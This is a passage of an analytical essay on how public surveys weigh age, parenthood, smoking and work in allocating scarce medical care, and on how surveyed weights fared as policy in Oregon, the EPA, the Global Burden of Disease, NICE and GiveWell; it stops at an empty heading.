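A proxy attribute is one that people respond to because of something it signals. Proxies matter to the argument about equality because someone who favours the young, or parents, can appear to be ranking people without thinking that the interests of those she favours count for more. She might favour the young only because they have more years left, and count every year equally. She might save a mother for her children's sake, while thinking the mother's own life worth no more than a childless woman's.

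### Holding the reason fixed

Researchers can test whether an attribute such as age is a proxy by varying it while holding the suspected underlying reason fixed. The Australian survey did this by giving young and old the same gain. If people still favour the young, the size of the gain can't be their only reason. They may care about age itself, or about something else linked to age that nobody has thought to hold fixed.

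Some people may use even race, which most consider irrelevant to triage, as a proxy for something else. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) asked 763 people, chosen to resemble the British population, which of two COVID-19 patients should get the only ventilator. Respondents could always choose to toss a coin instead. When the patients differed only in race, 66% chose the coin toss, 18% the white British patient and 16% the Black Caribbean one. News reports were describing higher death rates among black people, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that this led some respondents to see the black patient as worse off or less likely to survive, although the survey had said that the patients' chances were similar.

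The test therefore works only if respondents believe what researchers tell them. In the British study *Measuring people's preferences regarding ageism in health*, Tsuchiya, Dolan and Shaw told people that a treatment's benefit would last for a fixed time. Respondents still seemed to assume that it would last for the rest of the patient's life, unless the researchers had first asked them about a lifelong benefit. The researchers advise first asking respondents "the question you think they may have in mind".

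### Three grounds for favouring the young

Tsuchiya and her colleagues distinguish three reasons for giving priority to younger patients. Treating them usually produces more health, because they have more years ahead. They may be more productive, at work or in raising a family. And they have not yet had their "fair innings", a cricket term used here to mean a reasonable share of life. The philosopher John Harris, who later dismissed the Moral Machine, introduced the fair innings argument in 1985.

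The grounds give different answers when two patients would each live exactly ten more years:

| Ground | Patients aged 20 and 70 | Patients aged 5 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| More health gained | No priority | No priority |
| Productivity | The 20-year-old | The 30-year-old |
| Fair innings | The 20-year-old | The 5-year-old |

Someone who wants to produce the most health can give everyone's years equal weight. Someone who believes in fair innings gives a young person's extra year more weight, but can argue that this treats everyone the same over a whole life, since the old were once young. Some German lawyers and philosophers defend age limits in this way, according to *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*. This defence is less convincing for people who are already old when such a rule begins, because they get lower priority now without having had higher priority when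 they were young. Giving priority to productive people is harder to reconcile with equal concern, because it makes a patient's treatment depend on how useful she is to others.

Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Innings*, express the argument mathematically. Let g be a function that turns the length of a life into its moral value, and let g rise more slowly as the life gets longer. If a treatment adds d years, then:

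value of treating a patient = g(age + d) − g(age)

Suppose g is the square root, and the treatment would add 20 years to the life of a 40-year-old or a 60-year-old. Treating the younger patient is worth √60 − √40, or 1.42, and treating the older is worth √80 − √60, or 1.20, so the younger patient's 20 years count for nearly a fifth more. The two treatments would be equally valuable if the younger patient gained only about 16.6 years. Adler and colleagues call this 3.4-year difference the age premium.

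### When young and old gain the same

Adler and colleagues surveyed 2,011 French adults in January 2022 to find out whether the public agrees with the fair innings argument. Respondents chose between two patients who would die without treatment, or said they were indifferent. The researchers told them that both patients had led pleasant lives, would stay in good health and had the same income, which also removed at least part of the argument for favouring the more productive patient.

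| Patients' ages | Years the younger would gain | Years the older would gain | Chose the younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 40 | 20 | 49.7% |
| 40 and 60 | 20 | 20 | 41.4% |
| 40 and 60 | 1 | 20 | 17.5% |
| 20 and 60 | 20 | 20 | 46.6% |
| 60 and 80 | 20 | 20 | 56.2% |

When the gains were equal, about a third of respondents were indifferent and no more than a quarter chose the older patient. Many people therefore favour the young even when the young would not gain more. Doubling the 40-year-old's gain from 20 years to 40 raised her support by only eight percentage points, so most of the people who chose her would have done so without the extra years. But when she would live for just one more year, more than half of respondents chose the 60-year-old.

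Fair innings is the obvious explanation for the remaining preference, but may not be the only one. Support for the younger patient was highest when the patients were 60 and 80. Adler and colleagues suggest that some respondents thought the 80-year-old had already had a full life, while others may have doubted that the years from 80 to 100 would be as good as those from 60 to 80. But respondents had little reason to misunderstand how long the benefits would last. The survey happened to start with the case in which both patients would live to 80, which is close to what Tsuchiya and colleagues recommend.

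British respondents favoured the young more strongly. In three of Wilkinson and colleagues' scenarios, between 71% and 79% of respondents chose the younger of two patients who were 16 to 27 years apart in age but had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. When the patients were 71 and 72, 65% chose to toss a coin. Some of the larger figures may reflect respondents' difficulty in believing that an 82-year-old could expect to live as long as a 55-year-old. Frailty could outweigh age. When the choice was between a frail 66-year-old and a less frail 82-year-old, 44% chose the older patient and 31% the younger.

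Other results do not fit fair innings. The Australians who put adults ahead of babies when both would gain the same number of years cannot have been following it. In the German survey, 2,031 people also chose between patients described by six attributes. With everything else equal, they put a 43-year-old first, then a 25-year-old, a 68-year-old and an 87-year-old. People who went by years left or fair innings would not put the 43-year-old ahead of the 25-year-old. A concern for productivity might explain that choice, although 83.6% of the same sample had rejected giving priority to people of working age when asked directly. The Moral Machine found a large effect for age, but it cannot show which reason people had in mind because its dilemmas never held years of life fixed.

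### One 55-year-old or several 75-year-olds

Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 14,000 people in 12 countries, including Brazil, China, Uganda and the United States, for *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years*, the largest person trade-off study on age and life expectancy. Respondents chose whether to give a life-saving vaccine to one 55-year-old, who would live about 30 more years, or to one or more 75-year-olds, who would each live about 10 more years. The researchers describe the results in *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, an article on the website of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance.

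About two thirds chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. More people switched as the number of 75-year-olds rose, and on average people treated one 55-year-old as worth about two and a half 75-year-olds. That figure would be one if they counted every life equally, and three (30 ÷ 10) if they counted every year equally. In most of the countries it was below three.

The fair innings argument predicts a figure above three, because it gives a younger person's years extra weight beyond their number. If g is the square root, for example, the 55-year-old would be worth 3.2 of the older people. The average respondent instead gave extra weight to the older people's years. If 30 years for one person are worth the same as 25 years shared among two and a half people, each of the older people's years counts 1.2 times as much as one of the younger person's.

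This seems to contradict the French results, but there are several ways to reconcile them, all consistent with the average of two and a half. Many people may count lives rather than years, and a third of respondents treating everyone alike would lower an average that others had raised. People may also think that 30 more years are better than 10, but not three times as good. And respondents who favour the young may want to put them first without calculating a weight from their age.

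Some versions of the experiment also stated whether each person worked. If both did, or neither did, respondents valued saving one 55-year-old as much as saving just over two 75-year-olds. If only the 55-year-old worked, the number rose to more than three. If only the 75-year-old worked, many respondents preferred to save the 75-year-old. When a survey doesn't mention work, respondents will probably assume that a 55-year-old has a job and a 75-year-old does not, so a preference for saving workers could look like a preference for saving younger people.

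Work may itself be a proxy for other considerations. Parra-Mujica and colleagues think respondents considered people's contribution to society, how much they seemed to need the vaccine, and fairness. People who go out to work in a pandemic are also more likely to catch the virus and pass it on, so even someone with no interest in rewarding work would have a reason to vaccinate them first.

### What surveys show about parents

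Far fewer studies cover parenthood, and their results differ widely. Wilkinson and colleagues asked only one question about it, comparing a patient who had three young children with one who had no dependants. *Who Shall Not Be Treated* (Rogge and Kittel, 2016) used a 2011 survey in which people in 28 countries said which of two equally sick patients should have heart surgery first, or that the difference between them should not matter. *Attitudes of Germans towards distributive issues in the German health system* (Ahlert and Pfarr, 2014) analysed the German answers to the same questions, so its figures are not independent evidence.

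| Respondents | Choice | Favoured the parent | Favoured neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 763 in Britain | Who gets the last ventilator | 80% | 18% |
| 36,199 in 28 countries | Who has heart surgery first | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Germans with children | Who has heart surgery first | 33.5% | 66.5% |
| Germans without children | Who has heart surgery first | 29.1% | 70.5% |

Across 28 countries, support ranged from 19% in the Netherlands to 73% in the Philippines. These figures leave out the few people who put the childless patient first.

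One reason for the much higher British figure could be that a patient's life was at stake. Ahlert and Pfarr point out that the question about heart surgery does not suggest that the patient who waits will die. If people favour parents to protect their children, they should care more about parenthood when the children might lose a parent. But the British patient also had three children instead of one, and some people may have found it more callous to toss a coin for a life than to say that parenthood should make no difference.

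A 2002 study by the psychologist Adrian Furnham and his colleagues gives better evidence that the treatment matters, because the same participants ranked 16 imaginary patients for each of three operations (summarised in Furnham, Petrides and Callahan, *Prioritizing Patients for Surgery*, 2011). Whether a patient had children mattered for heart transplants and fertility treatment but not for nose surgery. The heart transplant result fits a concern for children who might lose a parent, but fertility treatment must involve something else, such as whether the patient already has a child.

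Furnham and his co-authors list four studies in which people with many dependants were given priority over people with few, though one of these concerned the electronic monitoring of offenders. They give the direction of each result but not its size. In their own study of 114 people, participants favoured married patients for kidney transplants and fertility treatment, but single patients for nose surgery. The researchers had predicted this, partly because they expected people to assume that married patients were more likely to have dependants. If participants chose for that reason, they were using marriage as a proxy for parenthood, which may itself be a proxy for harm to children.

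Only a few studies weigh parenthood against anything else. In the German choice experiment, family status had an importance of 7.9 on a scale on which all six attributes add up to 100, compared with 12.0 for age and 50.0 for the severity of the illness. But family status covered living with a partner and caring for relatives as well as having children. *Attitudes of Health Professionals concerning bedside rationing criteria* describes a survey of 254 Portuguese doctors and nurses. When patients differed in only one way, these professionals gave parents and younger patients the same moderate priority, an average of 1.0 on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers then set different criteria against each other:

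| Parent | Patient without children | Chose the parent | Chose the other | Chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 | Aged 20 | 27.5% | 19.3% | 53.2% |
| Joined the queue today | Has waited six months | 37.6% | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| 20% chance of living more than five years | Will live more than five years in perfect health | 28.4% | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| In moderate pain | In severe pain | 25.7% | 51.4% | 22.9% |

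The top row matters most for proxies, because years left and fair innings both favour the 20-year-old, yet slightly more of those who made a choice preferred the parent. So parenthood can matter to people for reasons unrelated to the patient's own future. But the gap is small, most respondents chose at random, and the sample does not represent Portuguese health workers, let alone the public.

None of these surveys varied what would happen to the children. A direct test would compare a parent whose partner could raise the children with one whose children would go into care, or a parent of toddlers with a parent of grown-up children. Until someone runs such a test, the idea that people favour parents for the children's sake is a plausible guess, supported mainly by the difference between the results for heart transplants and nose surgery.

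### Whether parents should come first

The philosopher Moti Gorin thinks this guess describes the right reason, whether or not it is most people's reason. In *Prioritizing Parents* (2021), he argues that people who care for dependent children should, for the children's sake, have some priority for scarce treatment, at least as a tie-breaker.

Gorin begins with a case in which parents had priority for bad reasons. In 1961 a hospital in Seattle appointed six laypeople and a doctor to decide which patients could use its few dialysis machines. They considered patients' church activity, marital status and income as well as their dependants. They worried about taxpayers having to support orphans and reasoned that a widow with three children could remarry more easily than one with six. Gorin thinks the scandal over this committee may explain why guidelines still ignore parenthood.

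He also rejects two more sympathetic arguments for giving parents priority. The first is that parents lose more by dying because they lose their children. He replies that other people care just as deeply about their work, pets or collections, and that hospitals should not decide whose attachments matter most. The second is that society must help parents do their duty. He replies that lawyers have duties to their clients too, and nobody thinks this should give them a better claim to a ventilator.

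The argument Gorin accepts starts from evidence that children who lose a parent have a higher risk of mental illness and suicide, sometimes into adulthood. Saving a caregiver therefore prevents more ill health than saving an otherwise similar patient. Hospitals already reason this way when they put medical staff first in a pandemic so that the staff can treat others. The American health department's 2005 plan for a flu pandemic gave high priority for vaccines to people who had regular contact with young babies, because the babies were too young to be vaccinated.

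On this argument, a parent's interests have no extra weight. Suppose two patients would each gain 20 QALYs from treatment, and that one has two children who would each lose 1.5 QALYs if she died. With every weight at 1, the totals are:

treating the parent: 20 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 23

treating the childless patient: 20

A survey might find that people treat a parent as worth 1.15 times as much as another patient, but the extra 0.15 reflects the children's interests rather than the parent's.

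One objection is that this penalises people for being childless, whether they cannot have children or have chosen not to, as they are entitled to do. Gorin replies that the policy does not judge their choice, because it responds only to harm that a child would suffer. This answers the charge of disrespect, but the childless patient still has lower priority for treatment. Gorin also argues that everyone was once a dependent child, so everyone benefits from a policy that keeps children's parents alive. That is a good argument for people who grow up under such a policy, but a weak one for a childless 50-year-old who loses a ventilator in the year the policy begins, because it did not protect them as a child.

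Gorin agrees that people who care for elderly parents or disabled siblings deserve the same priority as parents in principle, if their deaths would do as much harm. But he thinks there is less evidence of this harm and that their claims would be harder to check, whereas parenthood, he says, is easy to establish. Hospitals would then be using parenthood as a proxy for caregiving. A father who never sees his children might get priority, while a woman who looks after her disabled brother would not.

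### Smokers, workers and the poor

A person's conduct can also stand for more than one thing. People may give smokers lower priority because they blame smokers for their illness or expect them to benefit less from treatment. In the 28-country survey, 42.3% would operate on a non-smoker before a heavy smoker. The share ranged from just under 19% in Russia to 78% in the Philippines. In the same survey, 46.1% would operate on a 30-year-old before a 70-year-old. Rogge and Kittel admit that they cannot tell what reasons people had for these answers.

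They also reviewed earlier research and found that support for such criteria depends heavily on the type of question:

| What researchers asked | Favouring the young | Favouring people with healthy habits |
|---|---|---|
| Should the other group lose public health care? | Most said no | Mixed results |
| Should this group always have priority? | A minority agreed | A minority agreed |
| Does this matter as much as medical need? | Most said no | Most said no |
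| Can this play any part in setting priorities? | Not studied | From 25% in a Swedish survey to 90% of German students |
| Which of two otherwise identical patients should be treated? | Most chose the younger | Most chose the one with healthy habits |

One explanation is that many people would use age or conduct only to break a tie. But even in the survey of 28 countries, where the patients were equally sick, fewer than half of respondents used either criterion when they could say it should make no difference.

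Conduct often mattered less when respondents had other facts to consider. In the German choice experiment, lifestyle had an importance of only 0.8 out of 100. In Portugal, 30.3% chose a patient who had caught HIV through drug use but had an 80% chance of living more than five years, while 21.1% chose one who had caught it from a blood transfusion and had a 20% chance. Blame mattered more when weighed against pain relief. Slightly more of the Portuguese professionals chose the transfusion patient in moderate pain than the drug user in severe pain.

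Social role seems to matter most when it could save other people. In Britain, 63% of respondents gave the ventilator to a health worker over someone with a less essential job, and 33% tossed a coin. Portuguese professionals gave little priority to scientists and others who had served society, who scored an average of 0.3 on the same scale where parents scored 1.0. When the choice was between an ordinary parent and a childless scientist who had invented a cancer treatment, 45.9% preferred the parent and 12.8% the scientist. These samples are too different for a firm comparison, but the results suggest that people are more willing to protect someone others will need than to reward someone for past achievements.

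People's ranking of rich and poor can reverse depending on what income stands for. The Moral Machine's visitors tended to save executives before homeless people, but Furnham and his co-authors list four studies in which people put the poor before the rich, three of them about medical treatment. The researchers suggest that this is because rich patients can pay for private care. A rich pedestrian has no such alternative in a car crash, so the same person could favour the poor patient in the hospital and have no reason to favour the poor pedestrian.

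### Whether respondents favour people like themselves

People could also choose a ranking because it benefits them. In the 28-country survey, 47% of non-smokers put the non-smoker first, compared with 25% of smokers. About 44% of parents of young children supported priority for parents, compared with 38% of other respondents. These figures are adjusted for country, sex, education and other characteristics.

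German respondents in unpopular groups showed self-interest by asking for equal treatment, and hardly any claimed priority for their own group. Only about 1% of smokers wanted the smoker to have surgery first, while 82% said that smoking should make no difference, compared with 68% of non-smokers. A vote for equal treatment can therefore be just as self-interested as a vote for a ranking, so people who favour equality are not necessarily expressing a principle.

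Results for age are less consistent. Germans aged 50 or over were 35% to 45% less likely than younger ones to put the 30-year-old first. But in the 28 countries together, people aged 70 or over were more likely to do so, which Rogge and Kittel take as a sign of support for fair innings. Their estimate needs some care because their model counts the effect of retirement separately, and most people over 70 are retired. Being over 70 multiplies the odds of supporting the young by 1.29, while being retired multiplies them by 0.87. The combined effect is about 1.12, so a typical retired person over 70 differs only slightly from a younger person in work. In France, respondents over 34 were more likely than younger ones to be indifferent between the patients, but did not simply switch to favouring the old.

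Other evidence on whether people favour their own group is also mixed. Furnham and colleagues report that left-wing and right-wing participants each favoured patients who voted as they did, but another study found no such preference among religious believers. *Public opinion in vaccine allocation priority* reports only limited signs that people put their own group first for COVID-19 vaccines. Self-interest clearly affects how people rank smokers and probably has some effect on how they rank parents, but it does not explain most of the support for the young.

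### When nobody knows the reason

If researchers know only that people favour the young or parents, they cannot say who should get priority when the reason for favouring a group does not apply to one of its members. If people favour the young because they have more years left, a 30-year-old with a terminal illness should get no priority, but if they believe everyone deserves a fair innings, she should get a great deal. If people favour parents for their children's sake, a mother whose children are in their forties should get little or no priority, but if they want to reward people for raising a family, she should get as much as any other parent. If people give smokers less priority because they blame them for their illness, that reason does not apply to a smoker who needs surgery after a car crash that was not his fault, though he may still recover less well. An AI system that had learned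 only the average weight for each attribute would treat these people like everyone else of their age, family status or habits.

Using a weight without knowing the reason can also count the same reason twice. Suppose a health service took the 12-country result as a weight of 2.5 on a 55-year-old relative to a 75-year-old, and multiplied each patient's gain by it. Assuming full health, the totals would be:

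one 55-year-old: 2.5 × 30 = 75

one 75-year-old: 1 × 10 = 10

The 55-year-old would now come before seven 75-year-olds, although the average respondent valued her the same as two and a half of them. Respondents knew that she had 30 years to live, so they may already have counted those years before the health service multiplied by them again. If respondents were thinking in years, the weight on each of her years should be 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83, because she has three times as many left. That is lower than the weight on each of the older person's years.

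The same mistake is possible with parents. In the example of the two patients who would each gain 20 QALYs, a weight of 1.15 on the parent already includes the harm to her children. If the health service applied that weight and then added the children's three QALYs separately, her treatment would be worth 26 QALYs instead of 23.

A weight taken from a survey that holds the health gain fixed should avoid counting years twice, but only if respondents accept that the gain is fixed. Tsuchiya and colleagues' respondents often seemed to assume that the younger patient would live out a full life, whatever the researchers told them. A weight based on such answers would already include those extra years, and a health service that multiplied it by QALYs would count them again.

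## Whether the public accepts surveyed weights once they become policy

A health service can avoid counting the same years twice by calculating carefully, but it has less control over how people react when they learn that one patient's gain counts for more than another's. "The Moral Machine experiment" argued that rules for machines need public acceptance, and people who want the public's choices to set the weights expect the public to accept them. Several institutions have used or considered these or similar weights, so we can compare that prediction with what happened.

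### Oregon's telephone survey

In 1991 Oregon asked the federal government for permission to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line. The state planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature funded the first 587. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the main documents in the dispute that followed, including a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

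To estimate how much each treatment helped, the commission surveyed 1,001 Oregonians by telephone. They imagined living permanently with various symptoms and limitations, and rated each from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. The commission converted the average ratings into deductions from a full-health value of 1. Having to use a walker or wheelchair cost 0.373 and wearing glasses 0.055. Trouble with drugs or alcohol cost 0.455, more than any other symptom, which may partly reflect disapproval. The commission then calculated:

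net benefit = expected quality of life with treatment − expected quality of life without it

A treatment that saves a dying patient and restores full health has a net benefit of 1. If the patient survives but needs a wheelchair, the net benefit is 0.627. Respondents never said that wheelchair users should get lower priority, but the formula could have that effect. The same deduction favours treatments that prevent disability, since keeping someone out of a wheelchair has a net benefit of 0.373. If wheelchair users themselves put the loss at only 0.1, saving their lives would have a net benefit of 0.9 and preventing the disability 0.1.

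In August 1992 the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, rejected Oregon's plan. His department found considerable evidence that Oregon had valued a disabled person's life below other people's, contrary to the new Americans with Disabilities Act. It also criticised the survey, because people without disabilities tend to underestimate disabled people's quality of life. Oregon's commission had noticed that respondents who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did.

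Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had made little difference. The commission had used net benefit only to rank treatments within 17 broad categories, and had then moved many of them by hand. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that 53% of the treatments ended up at least 25 places from their rank before the hand adjustments. But the federal department pointed out that replacing all the survey's values with 0.5 would have moved more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places. A change of that size could decide whether Medicaid paid for a treatment near the cut-off.

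The department also objected to the changes made by hand, so a better survey would not have satisfied it. The commissioners had based those changes on community values such as "quality of life" and "ability to function". They had looked for these values in public hearings and at 47 local meetings, where about 1,000 people discussed what mattered to them. This discussion had not made the results acceptable to the department either. The department did not object to ranking treatments, and told Oregon that it could consider their cost.

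Seventy-one disability and other advocacy groups wrote to President Clinton to oppose Oregon's plan, according to Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993). His administration approved a revised version that March. It covered 568 treatments, left out 120, and extended Medicaid to another 120,000 people, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*. The argument about disability continued for decades. In its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), the National Council on Disability complained that Oregon was still using QALYs. The state legislature then voted to ban them, a decision Disability Rights Oregon celebrated in *Landmark Legislative Healthcare Wins for People with Disabilities*.

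### A lower price on lives over 70

When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses a pollution rule, it puts a dollar value on each death the rule would prevent. It had traditionally used the same value for everyone. Seelye and Tierney (2003) reported in the New York Times that officials had added an alternative calculation to two studies that used $3.7 million for a person under 70 and $2.3 million for an older person.

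The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003) attributes the discount to a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee, which suggested that older people would pay less for protection. The finding concerns what people would spend on their own safety. An older person might offer less because she has less money or fewer years to gain, without thinking that an older stranger's life should count for less.

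Critics called the policy the "senior death discount". AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, protested. The Los Angeles Times article *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes older people confronting EPA officials at a meeting in California. In May 2003 the EPA's head, Christie Whitman, announced that the agency would not use the discount in its decisions.

Newer evidence had also undermined the figure. Researchers at Resources for the Future, an American institute, had found no meaningful difference by age in what Americans would pay, and Jones-Lee told a newspaper that he would not argue for his own 1982 figure. John Graham, the White House official who had reportedly urged the EPA to use the discount, mentioned the newer evidence when he advised agencies to drop the discount. We can't tell whether the protests would have succeeded if the evidence had still supported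 the figure.

Grist reported that Whitman said she was not in the business of "putting a price on life", but Graham's advice kept a monetary value on each life and made it the same at every age. He also asked agencies to present a second calculation based on years of life saved, in which each year counted for more if the person was older. As the Center for Effective Government objected, this can still give an older person's life a lower total value, because she has fewer years left. The difference is harder to notice than separate values for older and younger people printed side by side.

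The discount was mild compared with those found in surveys that do ask about other people's lives. The EPA valued one younger person as much as 1.6 older ones. In the 12-country vaccine survey by Parra-Mujica and colleagues, the average respondent valued one 55-year-old as much as about two and a half 75-year-olds. So a weight can provoke a successful protest even if it is smaller than what a survey of the public would produce.

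One reason is that a survey counts each respondent once, while a protest draws mostly people who stand to lose. Here the protesters also had allies among environmentalists, many of whom would probably have opposed any change that weakened the case for cleaner air. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* condemns the discount as a "cynical tool" for making environmental rules look less valuable.

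### Age weights in the Global Burden of Disease

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease. Its unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Early versions gave more weight to years at some ages than at others. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the weight peaked at about 25 and then fell.

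Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, justified the age weights on the grounds that the young and the old depend on other adults. This is a judgement about social roles that experts, not the public, appear to have made. Age was an exception to the study's general approach, which, as the WHO's *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs* explains, ignored race, occupation and socioeconomic status.

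*Estimating the disability adjusted life years associated with COVID-19 in Iran* summarises two criticisms of the age weights. Some critics thought every year of life should count equally. Others said the weights did not match the values people actually hold, which is a reason to find out those values and perhaps use different weights. The study's organisers dropped age weights altogether in the 2010 edition. IHME, the research institute that runs the study, says it did so after criticism and a consultation with philosophers, ethicists and economists. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* gives a more practical reason, that removing them made DALYs easier to calculate and interpret.

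In the same edition, the organisers used answers from thousands of people around the world to decide how bad each condition is, a judgement they had previously left to experts. They made this change while removing the weights on the people who have those conditions. This case shows that weights chosen by experts can also be controversial, but it can't show how people react to surveyed age weights.

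### English weights for severity

In England, the Department of Health paid for a survey that asked the public whom to treat. The Department wanted drug prices to reflect the burden of an illness, meaning the QALYs that patients lose to it under current treatment. Rowen, Brazier and colleagues (2014) ran a choice experiment with 3,669 members of the public, reported in *Eliciting societal preferences for weighting QALYs according to burden of illness*. Respondents chose between two groups of patients who differed in how long they would live and how healthy they would be without treatment, and in how much treatment would improve each.

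The researchers limited what respondents could say about age by having each of them compare only patients who would have had the same number of years left to live without their illness. Varying this number would have drawn attention to the patients' ages, and the researchers describe age as a consideration that is "not politically desirable". Concern about what would be acceptable therefore influenced the results through the survey's design.

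Respondents favoured larger health gains and patients near the end of life. Their support for prioritising patients with a greater burden of illness appeared in some statistical models but not others. It became consistent only when the researchers left out 1,422 people who might have misunderstood the task. Among the remaining 2,247, each QALY of burden counted as much as 0.04 QALYs of benefit. An illness that deprived a patient of 20 QALYs would therefore add as much priority as 0.8 QALYs of benefit.

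The excluded respondents had preferred patients who would end up with more healthy years in total, even though the other group was worse off and would gain more from treatment. The researchers thought these respondents had picked the life they would want for themselves. That is plausible, but some may have believed that treatment is most worthwhile when it leaves a patient in good health. If so, the support for giving weight to burden of illness comes partly from excluding people who disagreed with it.

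NICE had to turn the government's plan into rules. Its Citizens Council had earlier debated how much age should matter. In January 2014, NICE rejected a proposal to consider how much patients "produce" or "consume", according to PharmaTimes' *NICE rejects “wider societal benefit” test for new drugs* (2014). That March, it proposed weights based on the share of remaining healthy life that patients lose, with a maximum weight of 2.5, according to PMLive.

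A three-month consultation drew more than 900 comments from 121 organisations and individuals. *NICE and value based pricing* (Raftery, 2014) reports that 33% thought the share of healthy life lost was a good measure of burden, 28% did not, and 39% partly agreed. NICE (2014) said there was no agreement and postponed the changes. Industry and patient groups each made up about a third of the organisations that responded, so the disagreement was among interested parties and is weak evidence of what the wider public would have accepted.

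NICE introduced severity weights in February 2022. A patient's QALYs count 1.2 times if the illness takes at least 85% of the patient's remaining healthy life, and 1.7 times if it takes at least 95%. Patients can also qualify by losing enough QALYs. In *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024) say that NICE gave little explanation of these figures. They used a person trade-off with 990 people to find out what weights the public would have chosen, comparing each severity group with patients who lose 20% of their future health.

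| Share of future health lost | NICE's weight | Public's median weight | Public's mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1.13 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.56 | 2.22 |
| 65% | 1 | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.75 | 2.56 |
| 85% | 1.2 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 1.61 | 2.55 |

The public would start giving extra weight at much less severe illnesses than NICE does. When asked directly, respondents on average said that "severe" began at a loss of 48% and "very severe" at 64%. But by the median, which Hayes and colleagues prefer, NICE already gives patients who lose 95% slightly more weight than the public would.

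The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry paid for this survey, and its members would benefit if NICE valued more of their drugs highly. The sample was also unusually well educated, and 65% of respondents agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible regardless of who receives it, which is hard to reconcile with any severity weight. Even so, the mismatch is too large to ignore. NICE had nevertheless used its weights for nearly three years, so weights can apparently last without matching what the public says in surveys.

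### Recipients who would not trade lives for cash

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has gone further than most in using surveyed weights. It has to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that give cash to poor families, and for years it did this using the median of weights its own staff suggested. In 2019 it paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to interview about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana.

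GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two kinds of question. In one, respondents said what they would pay for a medicine that lowered the risk of death over ten years from 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. For a young child they offered about $204 on average, which implies a value per death avoided of:

$204 ÷ 0.005 = about $41,000

In the other, they chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme might save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the second would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families.

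GiveWell expresses its moral weights in a common unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year:

| Source of the weight | Preventing a death under five | Preventing a death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choosing for the community | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, revised 2019 weights | 100 | 100 |
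| GiveWell, 2020 weights for malaria deaths | 116.9 | 83.1 |

GiveWell therefore moved towards the respondents' views but stopped well short of adopting them. It had previously given more weight to people over five, and some staff had considered adults' economic contributions. By 2020 it gave the most weight to young children, as the respondents had.

The highest estimates depend heavily on people who refused to trade lives for cash. In the community choices, 38% always saved the children, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. Another 8% always chose the cash, and 54% switched between the two. Some of those who never switched said that life is sacred and cannot be compared with money. Using the median would keep these answers from dominating the result, but GiveWell would then be making a trade that more than a third of respondents refused to make.

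GiveWell doubted that these answers were a sound basis for policy. When interviewers asked whether a risk of 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was larger, only about 34% of respondents answered correctly. Some estimates implied that saving people over 40 had negative value. In its new formula, GiveWell gave 60% of the weight to answers from about 70 of its largest donors, 10% to a staff member's earlier weights, and 30% to years of life lost (GiveWell, 2020). The last component was partly a stand-in for the African survey, whose results were too uneven to use directly.

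In 2025 IDinsight tried clearer explanations, more time to think and rewards meant to encourage honest answers. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents in Kenya still said no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life. This makes confusion a less likely explanation, though respondents may have wanted to avoid sounding callous.

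IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* argues that the survey gave poor people some influence over a funder that directed $397 million in 2024, and that their answers moved money towards health charities. GiveWell said the changes had no major effect on its recommendations in 2019, although the 2020 weights made three health charities look 4% to 13% more cost-effective compared with cash. The survey did have influence, but this is hardly a test of public acceptance, because a villager in Ghana who disliked the weights could not vote GiveWell out or take it to court.

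### Weights that nobody wrote down

*Social value of a childhood QALY* found that the committee that advises Australia's government on drug funding tended to favour treatments for children between 2005 and 2023, although Australia has no rule that health gains for children count for more. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the quality of the evidence, the cost to the government, the rarity of the condition and whether the treatment was a vaccine.

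The committee may have been responding to something else the researchers did not measure. If it did favour children, no published weight showed this, and anyone who objected would have had to infer it from hundreds of pages of decisions or a statistical analysis. A lack of protest would therefore be poor evidence that the public agreed.

Leaving the weight unwritten fits the preference for case-by-case decisions that Sellars and colleagues heard from many Australians. But a committee working this way can also give weight to a characteristic the public would reject, and this is hard to detect if the committee never states its reasons as a number.

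### What people objected to

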